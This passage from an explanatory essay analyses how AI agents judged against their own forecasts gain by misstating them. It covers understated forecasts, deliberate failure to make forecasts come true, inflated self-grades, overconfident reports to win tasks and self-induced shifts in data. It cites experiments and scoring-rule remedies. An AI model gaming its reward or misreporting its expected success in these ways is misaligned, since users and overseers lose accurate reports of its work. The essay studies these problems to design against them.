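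Something similar holds in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Many such systems estimate each situation's value, which is the total future reward from it. They correct this estimate using the prediction error, the amount by which events turn out better or worse than estimated. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to maximize the expected sum of its future prediction errors. If its estimates stay frozen while it acts, the estimates for all later situations cancel out of the sum, leaving the true value of its behaviour minus its original estimate. The agent cannot change that original estimate, so it behaves just as it would if it were maximizing value.

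But Gershman's agent also chooses its own goals, and each goal has a different estimate. Suppose one goal is worth 100 and the agent estimates 95, while another is worth 50 and it estimates 20. The expected surprises are 5 and 30, so the agent pursues the less valuable goal. Gershman wants this effect because it stops the agent from repeating what it has already mastered. An AI that picked its own assignments this way would favour work it underrates. Gershman also describes a mixture of value and expected surprise. With equal weights, the goals score 52.5 and 40, and the agent chooses the more valuable one.

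### Plans that change the forecast

An agent may instead work out what it would forecast under each plan and use that forecast to judge the plan. This is Kőszegi and Rabin's early commitment, in which the choice becomes the reference point. If m is a plan's average result and D its average shortfall below m (counting results above m as zero), the plan scores

m − η(λ − 1)D

As in Kőszegi and Rabin's version, the second term is a penalty for unpredictability. Compare a routine plan that always earns 60 with an ambitious one that earns 100 four times out of five and otherwise nothing:

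| Forecast | Routine plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 | 60 | 76 |
| Fixed at 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Matches whichever plan it chooses | 60 | 48 |

With either fixed forecast, the agent chooses the ambitious plan, which earns 80 on average. It chooses the routine plan only when the forecast changes with the plan. The agent's forecast of 60 is then accurate, but the agent achieves less than it would with the ambitious plan.

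This agent avoids even pleasant surprises, which goes beyond the predictability users often want. If the routine plan had a 10% chance of earning 100 instead of 60, its score would fall from 60 to 56.8, so the agent would prefer the plan without that chance. The agent also has a reason to find out its result before it records a forecast. Under the ambitious plan, it would give up as many as 32 points to learn the result in advance, even if it could use the information only to adjust its forecast.

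### A forecast the agent can alter

Now suppose the agent can change the forecast directly, perhaps by editing a stored number or by choosing which evidence to look at. If it knows that it will earn 50 points, each point it takes off the forecast raises its score by η, however low the forecast already is, so it maximizes its score by forecasting the lowest number it can write down.

A cost for errors puts a limit on this. Let the cost be (k/2)(x − f)², where k sets how heavily errors count. If the agent understates a known result by e, it gains ηe and loses (k/2)e². The difference is greatest when

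e = η/k

With η = 1 and k = 0.1, the agent forecasts 10 points too low, which gains it 10 and incurs a penalty of 5. Doubling k halves the understatement, but no finite k removes it, because this rule barely penalizes a very small error, which still earns η per point. Loss aversion has no effect, since the agent never forecasts more than it knows it will get.

When the result is uncertain, loss aversion makes the understatement larger. If m is again the average result, the best forecast satisfies

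m − f = (η/k)[1 + (λ − 1) × the chance of a result below f]

For an even chance of 0 or 100, with the same k, the agent forecasts 30 instead of 50.

Errors may also harm an agent even if nobody designed a penalty for them, because many agents use the same estimates to decide what to do. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent could be happy at every step if it fixed all its value estimates below the worst possible level. For example, if rewards are never negative and each future step counts 90% as much as the one before, an estimate of −10 for every situation guarantees a pleasant surprise of at least 1 per step. But the agent would take no sensible actions, since every situation would look equally bad.

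Milder pessimism can backfire too. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or accept a reward of −1 once to reach a place that pays 2 on every later step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, so it gets no reward and no happiness. A slightly optimistic one moves, and is unhappy for one step and then happy for many, until it learns to expect the reward.

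Gershman similarly argues that an agent seeking positive surprises would find it hard to benefit from self-deception. If it made everything rewarding, nothing would exceed its expectations. If it slowed its learning to keep surprises large, it would earn less reward. The second point holds only if the agent uses the same estimate to choose actions and to judge their results. An agent that kept accurate estimates for choosing and lower ones for judging could keep its surprises large without losing reward.

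*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a partly parallel experiment in which agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing and for relieving three internal "needs" that built up over time. Some agents could also reset all their needs to zero, which changed a number inside the reward calculation but did not advance the task. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

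The reward favoured finishing the task over giving it up. Relieving needs could earn an agent at most 0.75 per attempt, while a route that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal earned at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked. The agents did not learn this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. When needs grew at the slower of two rates, they pressed the reset less often than chance. In that setting, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 20 to only 3, while a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20.

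The experiment does not test the formula η/k, because resetting a need is not the same as lowering a forecast. But it does suggest a limit on what such formulas can predict. They describe an agent that finds the best available strategy, and a real learner with an easy way to adjust its own reward may do much worse.

### When a high forecast pays

An agent has a reason to forecast too much when the forecast itself earns something, as when a user gives the job to whichever system promises the most. Suppose each forecast point brings the agent b points, and it again knows its result. Raising a forecast that is below the result gains b and gives up η. Raising one that is already above the result gains b and gives up ηλ. With the same error cost as before, the agent's best forecast is:

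| Reward per forecast point | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| b less than η | Too low by (η − b)/k |
| b between η and ηλ | Accurate |
| b greater than ηλ | Too high by (b − ηλ)/k |

With η = 1 and λ = 3, any b between 1 and 3 produces an accurate forecast, whereas without loss aversion only b = 1 would. Loss aversion can therefore help keep an AI honest, provided it has a moderate incentive to promise a lot.

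There is some evidence that language models inflate their assessments of their own work when doing so raises their reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When the models' grades for their own work determined their reward, the grades rose substantially but accuracy did not. The effect was strongest on ambiguous tasks such as summarizing. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though the models could remain somewhat overconfident. The same incentive applies to forecasts, though a model makes them before the work rather than after. Africa and Ting also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't directly affect its reward.

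### A forecast learned from past results

Many systems learn what to expect by keeping a running average. After each result, the forecast moves a fraction *a* of the way towards that result. An agent can influence this kind of forecast through the results it produces, although it cannot edit the forecast directly.

Suppose the agent normally earns 50 per period, forecasts 50, and has a chance to earn an extra 100 once. If a is one half, taking the windfall changes its score as follows:

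| Period | Result | Forecast | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | +200 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | −150 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | −75 |
| 4 | 50 | 62.5 | −37.5 |
| All later periods | 50 | Falling towards 50 | −37.5 |

The windfall immediately adds 200 to the agent's utility, 100 from the points themselves and 100 from exceeding the forecast. It also raises the forecast, so ordinary results fall short until the forecast returns to normal. These shortfalls total 100 points and lower utility by 300, because losses count three times as much as gains. An agent that plans ahead and weighs all periods equally therefore refuses the windfall.

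The value of a does not affect the totals. A small a makes the later shortfalls smaller but prolongs them, and for a windfall of w they always add up to w. The agent gains (1 + η)w now and loses ηλw later, so it refuses whenever

η(λ − 1) > 1

Under the same condition, Kőszegi and Rabin's agent refuses a free ticket with a small enough chance of winning when it commits early. At λ = 2 the agent is indifferent, and with less loss aversion it accepts.

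Whether the agent refuses depends on how far ahead it looks. If it considers only the current period, it accepts the windfall of 200. If it weights each period 5% less than the one before, the later losses total about 271 with a at one half, and it still refuses. With a at one tenth, the losses arrive more slowly and total about 197, so it narrowly accepts. Its choice also depends on when the task ends: with a at one half, it accepts a windfall in the last period or the one before, and refuses any earlier one. An agent that could choose when to deliver an unusually good result would hold it back until near the end.

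By contrast, a lasting improvement of 100 per period, again with a at one half, is worth having if it continues for at least four periods. The agent also has no reason to fail on purpose to lower its forecast, because giving up 100 points once loses it 400 immediately and gains it only 100 later. The danger in this design is that the agent will pass up successes it cannot repeat.

*The emergence of segregation* (2020) simulates aspirations that adapt in this way, though without loss aversion or planning. Its learners try to coordinate with one another, and each compares its payoffs with an aspiration that drifts towards its average payoff. Very slow drift made little difference, but faster drift reduced coordination and eventually destroyed it.

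### Experiments with rewards that depend on expectations

Rewarding an agent relative to its expectations can also help it learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained simulated agents to find food in a small grid with walls and hazards. The designers cared only about how much food the agents collected, but they gave the agents a different reward to learn from. It combined up to three parts:

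- the objective reward, which was 1 for each step spent at the food, −1 at a poisoned square and zero elsewhere
- that reward minus the agent's own current estimate of the value of its action
- that reward minus a fixed aspiration level

Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and the aspiration level that led each type of agent to collect the most objective reward. These are the average totals for the best agents, over 2,500 steps when the food stayed in one place and 5,000 steps when it moved every 1,250:

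| What the agent learned from | Food stays | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Comparison with its own estimate | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with an aspiration level | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made empty squares look worse than unexplored ones, so the agent kept searching. Both comparisons helped when the food moved, because they kept the agent from overvaluing the old location. In a simplified version with four squares, an agent rewarded only for food eventually valued the food square at 100, while one that made both comparisons valued it at about 1 and left soon after the food disappeared.

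How well the agent learned depended heavily on the level of its aspiration. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 receives a reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square, so it will probably never find the food. This is the closest the experiments come to an understated forecast, and it shows how an agent can collect a high score for achieving nothing. When the aspiration was too high, every square the agent visited looked bad, and it again learned poorly.

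Dubey and colleagues also report that agents with low expectations were "very happy" while performing badly. However, the researchers varied the equivalent of η, the weight on the comparison with the agent's estimate, rather than the estimate itself. The finding therefore does not show what happens when an agent lowers its forecast.

Expectations could also correct excessive pessimism. In a larger grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to a random square. Agents with only an aspiration level came to rate ordinary squares so badly that some began to avoid the food, apparently because reaching it returned them to those squares. For an agent that also compared results with its own estimates, getting zero on those squares counted as a gain because its estimates were lower. This agent collected 130 on average, compared with 103 for agents with only an aspiration level.

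Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, added a further penalty to this reward, based on whether the agent inferred that it was in "pain". The agent inferred this from whether its recent rewards had been negative. In a grid where the food moved, the best agents that compared results with their own estimates averaged 2,371 without the penalty and 3,896 with it. A version that inferred pain almost constantly reached 4,198. One of the best agents of this last type had a negative total reward throughout its life, by its own measure, but found more food than its counterpart with ordinary pain. An agent's score against its expectations can therefore be a very poor guide to how well it does its job.

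None of these agents could choose its aspiration level or edit its estimates, and losses did not count more than gains. The experiments show that such rewards can be useful, so designers may have good reasons to use them. The experiments do not show whether a more capable agent would learn to manage its own expectations.

### Pessimism without a motive

An AI's forecasts may be too low even if it gains nothing from lowering them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022), in *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence*, study people who learn about something from how much they enjoyed it, but forget that part of their enjoyment came from surprise. A diner who expected a wonderful meal and got a decent one remembers the restaurant as bad.

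Suppose she expects 100 and gets 80. With η = 1 and λ = 3, her total utility is 20. If she thinks that gains and losses matter only a third as much as they do, she concludes that the meal itself was worth 60. If she had gotten 120, she would have concluded that it was worth 130. She therefore exaggerates the bad surprise by 20 and the good one by 10.

Her forecast eventually stops falling, because a lower forecast makes disappointment rarer and pleasant surprises more frequent. If meals are equally likely to be worth 80 or 120, it settles at about 97. If they are equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, it settles at about 86, although the average is 100 in both cases. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong prove that the bias grows with outcome variability, η and λ, and disappears without loss aversion. They also find that a learner of this kind tends to give up too soon on worthwhile but risky options.

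An AI would make the same mistake if it stored its total scores and later learned from them as if they were plain results. Without correction, its forecast for the 80-or-120 task would settle at about 93. This confusion is easy to build in. Dubey and colleagues' agents learned their estimates from the adjusted reward, not from the food alone, but they had no loss aversion, so bad surprises did not get extra weight.

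An AI that misreads its scores could look from the outside as if it were forecasting low to protect its score. Testing it on tasks with a known, constant result would help to distinguish the two cases. An AI that misreads its scores eventually forecasts such a result correctly, while one that gains from low forecasts still understates it by η/k.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong also ask when someone else, such as a firm that wants a good reputation, would benefit from lowering the learner's expectations. If she knows little about the firm, it can gain by promising less, because the pleasant surprise more than makes up for her lower initial opinion. If she is already confident in her opinion, promising less doesn't work, but the firm can still improve her final opinion by saving its best results for last. An AI that depends on the approval of users who learn in this way would have the same incentives,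 even if it kept its own forecasts accurate.

### An agent that stops when it has done enough

So far the agent has always valued extra points. A satisficer instead searches until it finds something that meets its aspiration level and then stops, so that level determines how much work it does. The term comes from the work of the economist Herbert Simon.

Suppose each attempt at a task produces a result anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, and uses resources worth 2 points. The agent keeps trying until a result reaches its aspiration level:

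| Aspiration level | Average attempts | Average result | Result minus resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

If the agent sets its aspiration level to an accurate forecast of the last column, it must aim for 80, the only level that equals its own net result. This is also the best level it could choose. But if it wrongly forecasts 50, it makes two attempts instead of five and ends up with 71.

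A satisficer gains nothing from exceeding its aspiration level. But if its aspiration level follows a forecast it can alter, lowering the forecast is one of the easiest ways to reach that level. An agent that learns from its results can correct a forecast that is too low. For example, if it forecasts 50 and averages 71, it raises its aspiration level to 71, then to about 79, and soon to 80.

Experience does not correct forecasts in this way when the agent can stop exactly at its aspiration level. If an AI forecasts that it will find 4 errors in a program and quits after finding 4, its forecast is correct even if the program contains 20. Any lower forecast would also have come true. Scoring the forecast for accuracy would not reveal that the AI could have found more, because the forecast determines when it stops.

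Research on satisficing algorithms mostly takes the aspiration level as given. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown chances of success. While every action falls short of the aspiration level, the agent favours those it has tried least. Once some exceed the level, it favours those it has tried most. The paper proves that the agent eventually settles on an action above the level if one exists. With success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, an aspiration of 70% would therefore lead it to the best action, while an aspiration of 30% could leave it with the worst. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) likewise derives the expected reward from a satisfaction threshold, below which the agent searches for a new strategy and above which it keeps the current one.

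*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a measure called subjective regret, the total amount by which rewards fall short of the aspiration level. The agent can calculate subjective regret from what it observes, unlike ordinary regret, which compares its rewards with those of the best possible action. But lowering the aspiration level reduces subjective regret without improving any reward, so the measure would be a poor target for an agent that could set its own level.

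Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, avoid this by having the user set the aspiration. The user specifies a range of acceptable average totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The agent has a model of its environment and proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates which average totals it can achieve from its current situation.
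2. It chooses among actions, at random if necessary, and gives each action its own aspiration, so that together they average out to something the user accepts.
3. After acting, it sees which situation has resulted and works out an aspiration suited to it.
4. It repeats these steps until the task ends.

The aspiration for each step responds to news. An agent that must average 10 might aim for 14 after good luck and 6 after bad. But the adjustments must preserve the original average, so the agent cannot satisfy the user's request by lowering its forecasts. It also gains nothing by beating a forecast. The method works only for aspirations that are achievable according to the agent's model, so a model that is too pessimistic could still rule out a request the agent was able to fulfil.

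## Ways to keep such an AI's forecasts accurate

If an AI's aspiration level follows its forecast, the AI gains by lowering the forecast, unless it also loses something by being wrong. Designers can create that loss by rewarding accuracy, or they can prevent the part of the system that pursues the score from influencing the forecast.

### Rewarding accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than to report what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an AI believes that it will complete a task with probability p and reports q, its average penalty is

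p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p, so the AI does best to be honest.

Some developers already train language models this way. The usual method rewards a model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a small model also state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty from its reward. On the type of question it had trained on, the model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% under the usual reward, and its average calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward.

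A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster has no other stake in what it reports. An AI that uses its forecast as its aspiration level does have one. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that η = 1 and λ = 3, and that the Brier penalty has weight w. The AI's best forecast is then

q = p − (3 − 2p)/(2w)

or zero if this is negative. With w = 1, an AI that has an 80% chance of success forecasts 10%.

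A designer might try to cancel the AI's stake in its forecast by rewarding higher forecasts. The right reward would be 3 − 2p per unit of forecast, but setting it requires knowing p, which the designer wanted to learn from the forecast. Offsetting the AI's actual gains and losses would also work, but then the aspiration level would no longer affect its score.

### Accurate forecasts of failure

The term p(1 − p) causes a further problem when the AI can choose how well to do. Suppose it is rewarded only for accurate forecasts and would succeed 90% of the time if it tried. If it tries and forecasts honestly, its average penalty is 0.09. It can avoid any penalty by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose.

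Damani and colleagues considered a similar worry, that a model might give answers it knows to be wrong and report no confidence in them, and proved that their reward prevents this. An honest model with probability p of success earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a better chance of success always raises its average reward. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, an honest model with a 60% chance of success averages about −0.07. It could get zero instead by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

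Even with the Brier score, the reward for accuracy must not be too large. With weight w, an honest AI that is judged only on success and accuracy earns on average

p[1 − w(1 − p)]

This is the value of Kőszegi and Rabin's free lottery ticket for a prize of 1, with w in place of η(λ − 1). Rewarding accuracy therefore discourages an AI from taking chances in the same way as loss aversion discourages a person who commits early. The designer faces a trade-off, because an AI that also compares its results with its forecast needs a large w to keep the forecast close to the truth:

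| Weight on accuracy (w) | Forecast by an AI with an aspiration level and an 80% chance | Lowest chance worth attempting for an honest AI without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Any |
| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 66% | 80% |
| 10 | 73% | 90% |

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast may also affect whether the AI succeeds. People may give more computing time to an AI that expects to do well, or the AI may stop working once it has met its forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a general framework for predictions that influence what they predict, which can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

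Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied which forecasts proper scoring rules reward in this situation. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate once its own influence is taken into account. Suppose, for example, that an AI's chance of success is 20% plus half of whatever chance it forecasts. Only a forecast of 40% is a fixed point, but neither of these rewards makes it the best choice:

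| Forecast | Actual chance of success | Average Brier penalty | Chance of success minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Rewarding the AI for accuracy, or for both accuracy and success, doesn't make it forecast truthfully. If only accuracy is rewarded, it forecasts a 0% chance of success, because low forecasts make failure more likely and so make the outcome easier to predict. If success is also rewarded, it forecasts 100% to get more help.

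Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For yes-or-no questions, they construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer wants. But under these rules, accuracy affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI might learn to forecast well only at those probabilities. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

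Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest asking for conditional forecasts, in which the AI would state its chance of success for each amount of computing time. If the forecast affects success only by changing how much time people give the AI, these chances do not depend on the forecast, and an accurate answer always exists. The usual scoring rules may still fail to elicit that answer, because the AI can influence which amount people choose and will favour the one with the most predictable result.

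Boeken and colleagues therefore also propose scoring the AI on an estimate of the gap between its forecast and the actual probability, instead of on a single outcome. For a yes-or-no task, one could run the task twice independently and multiply the two errors. On average, this product equals the squared gap. In the example, it averages zero for a forecast of 40% and 0.04 for a forecast of 0%, so the honest forecast scores better. Such a score removes the reward for predictable failure, but it gives the AI no reason to succeed, because every accurate forecast scores equally well whether the AI always succeeds or never does. If the designer adds a reward for success, the AI again has a stake in what it forecasts.

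### Keeping the planner from influencing the forecast

Instead of offsetting the AI's stake, designers can try to remove its reason to influence the forecast. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such reasons with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an AI that compares its results with its forecast, the diagram has two paths:

- plan → result → score
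- plan → forecast → score

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to change the agent's score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path leads from the agent's decision through the variable to the score. Here the forecast lies on such a path. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is, or whether the AI would gain by raising or lowering the forecast.

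Removing either arrow on the second path removes the incentive. Without the arrow from forecast to score, the AI's aspiration level no longer matters. To remove the arrow into the forecast, a designer might have a separate model make the forecast and reward that model only for accuracy. The planner then can't edit the forecast directly, but the forecaster needs to see the plan to predict its result, so the planner can still lower the forecast by choosing a plan with a lower expected result. This is why an AI whose forecast matches its plan prefers a routine job that always earns 60 to an ambitious one that averages 80.

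Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the arrow in place but have the agent ignore it when it evaluates its options. Applied to forecasts, their method works as follows:

1. The designers choose a default plan, which must not depend on what the AI is about to decide.
2. They work out what the forecast would be under the default plan.
3. The AI evaluates every available plan as if the forecast had that value.
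4. It carries out the best plan, and the real forecast changes however it will.

If the routine job is the default, the AI holds the forecast at 60. The ambitious job then scores 76 and the routine one 60, so the AI takes the ambitious job. It would also accept a one-off windfall that raises its later forecasts, because it evaluates the windfall as if it left those forecasts unchanged. Its actual score drops when ordinary results later fall short of the raised forecasts, but the designers wanted the extra points.

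Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its actions as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, an AI could adjust to a forecast that someone else has lowered, but have no reason to lower the forecast itself.

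Personal equilibrium and a path-specific objective both treat the expectation as given, but only personal equilibrium requires it to match what the agent then does. In the example, the AI judges itself against a forecast of 60 but averages 80. The designers could raise the forecast to 80 by making the ambitious job the new default. The ambitious job would still win, by 48 to 0, so the AI's plan and its forecast would agree, as in a personal equilibrium. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the default keeps following the AI's current behaviour, the usual guarantees that its learning will converge no longer apply.

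The forecaster needs similar treatment if its forecasts affect outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it scores best when its effect on the outcome is taken into account, and performatively stable if it scores best given the outcomes it has produced. This resembles the difference between committing early and acting on a fixed expectation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones. One training method can find them by repeatedly adjusting the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then observing the new probabilities. In the earlier example, a forecast that starts at 0% moves to 20%, 30% and 35%, and approaches 40%.

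Path-specific objectives have three main weaknesses. Whoever chooses the default forecast can still make the AI more or less cautious. Designers also must know what would have happened under the default plan, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot establish this when effects unfold over several steps. Finally, an AI can change its forecasts without any incentive to do so. In a simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to alter users' interests. The interests drifted more slowly, but they still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

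### Learners that change what they predict

The news simulation came from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which tested whether learning systems would make their own tasks easier. In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became easier to predict in the next round. When the program was trained to reduce only its current error, its predictions stayed near zero, because making the next round easier did not reduce that error.

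Krueger and colleagues then added an outer process that trained many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the deliberate error. Each program was still trained to reduce only its current error, but the outer process favoured those whose past errors had made the present task easier. A separate forecaster could learn to do the same if developers kept selecting the versions with the best accuracy records, even if they never rewarded it for influencing results.

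An outer process was not always necessary. In another test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It was meant to maximize only the current round's reward, which is always higher for defecting. One common learning algorithm nevertheless kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because in its experience cooperation had mostly followed earlier cooperation.

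Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the next round easier usually helped a different learner. This reduced the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues retested the method in that simulation, users' interests drifted more slowly at first but further in the end, because the method also made the recommendations more accurate.

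### Language models' forecasts of their own success

In more recent experiments, language models asked to forecast their own results usually forecast too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its success on programming tasks. In one experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but they accepted too many contracts because those forecasts were too optimistic. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned from failure to decline more often, but none became fully realistic.

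*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same bias in newer models. Before attempting command-line tasks, they overestimated their success rate by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set and by 15 to 41 on a harder set.

Having another model make the forecast need not make it less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When they saw a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record. Most of these predictions were about behaviour rather than success, but the results suggest that a designer who separates the forecaster from the planner loses little information that only the planner has.

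*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) is the closest test of whether incentives change such forecasts. The model gpt-oss-120b earned a fee whenever a simulated user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told it that its true chance of success was either 85% or 15%, and it chose which of the two to report. It claimed 85% on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%, and almost never claimed 15% when its chance was 85%.

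In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions:

| Measure | Asked directly | Playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when the answer was correct | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The incentive made the model's reports less informative as well as more optimistic, so a user could not correct them by subtracting a constant. But Arghal and colleagues had told the model that it was a "strategic" agent and should maximize its payoff, so their experiment does not show how often models distort their forecasts unprompted. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a related case, in which a model gains influence over a group's decision by reporting more confidence. It proposes a scoring mechanism that accounts for how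 each report changes who gets influence, although exaggeration may still benefit a model close to the cutoff.

Both studies reward high reports. Neither sets a model's target from its own forecast, which would reward low forecasts. An experiment could test the effect of that incentive by giving a model the same tasks under two conditions. In one, the model would earn a bonus for beating its own forecast, and in the other, for beating a target set by someone else. If its forecasts were lower in the first condition but its results were the same, it would be understating what it expects. If its results fell too, its forecasts might still be accurate, but it would be achieving less to keep its target easy to beat.

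### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Sometimes any of several forecasts would prove accurate if made. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on its prediction. Any of the forecasts 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if the newspaper published it.

The three accurate forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, have average Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that optimises its Brier score will therefore avoid 60% and be indifferent between 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail. If the lowest accurate forecast were 15% instead of 10%, the forecaster would score better by announcing 90% and making a run likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scoring rule always favours either the lowest or the highest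 accurate forecast.

Training the AI to ignore its own influence removes this preference, but the outcome then depends on its first forecast. If the AI repeatedly updates its forecast to match what happened, starting below 60% leads to 10%, and starting above 60% leads to 90%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods of this kind settle on the prediction with the highest loss, once the prediction's influence on the outcome is taken into account. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also questions the value of predictors that shape events and are then hard to tell apart from the truth.

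The same problem affects the AI that stops checking a program once it has found the 4 errors it forecast. A path-specific objective prevents it from lowering its forecast on purpose, but if the default forecast is 4, it still stops after finding 4. Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred personal equilibrium would select the plan the agent likes best, which may not be the most useful to the user.

The AI could give conditional forecasts, such as 4 errors found in one hour, 12 in four hours and 20 in ten, and let the user decide how long it should work. However, she would see the result only for the time she chose. An AI with a reason to prefer the short job could claim that ten hours would turn up only 5 errors, and if she believed it, she would not choose ten hours and would never learn that the claim was false. She could guard against this by occasionally choosing the time at random, as some work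 on forecasting for decision-makers proposes, but the AI would then sometimes work for ten hours when one would have been enough.
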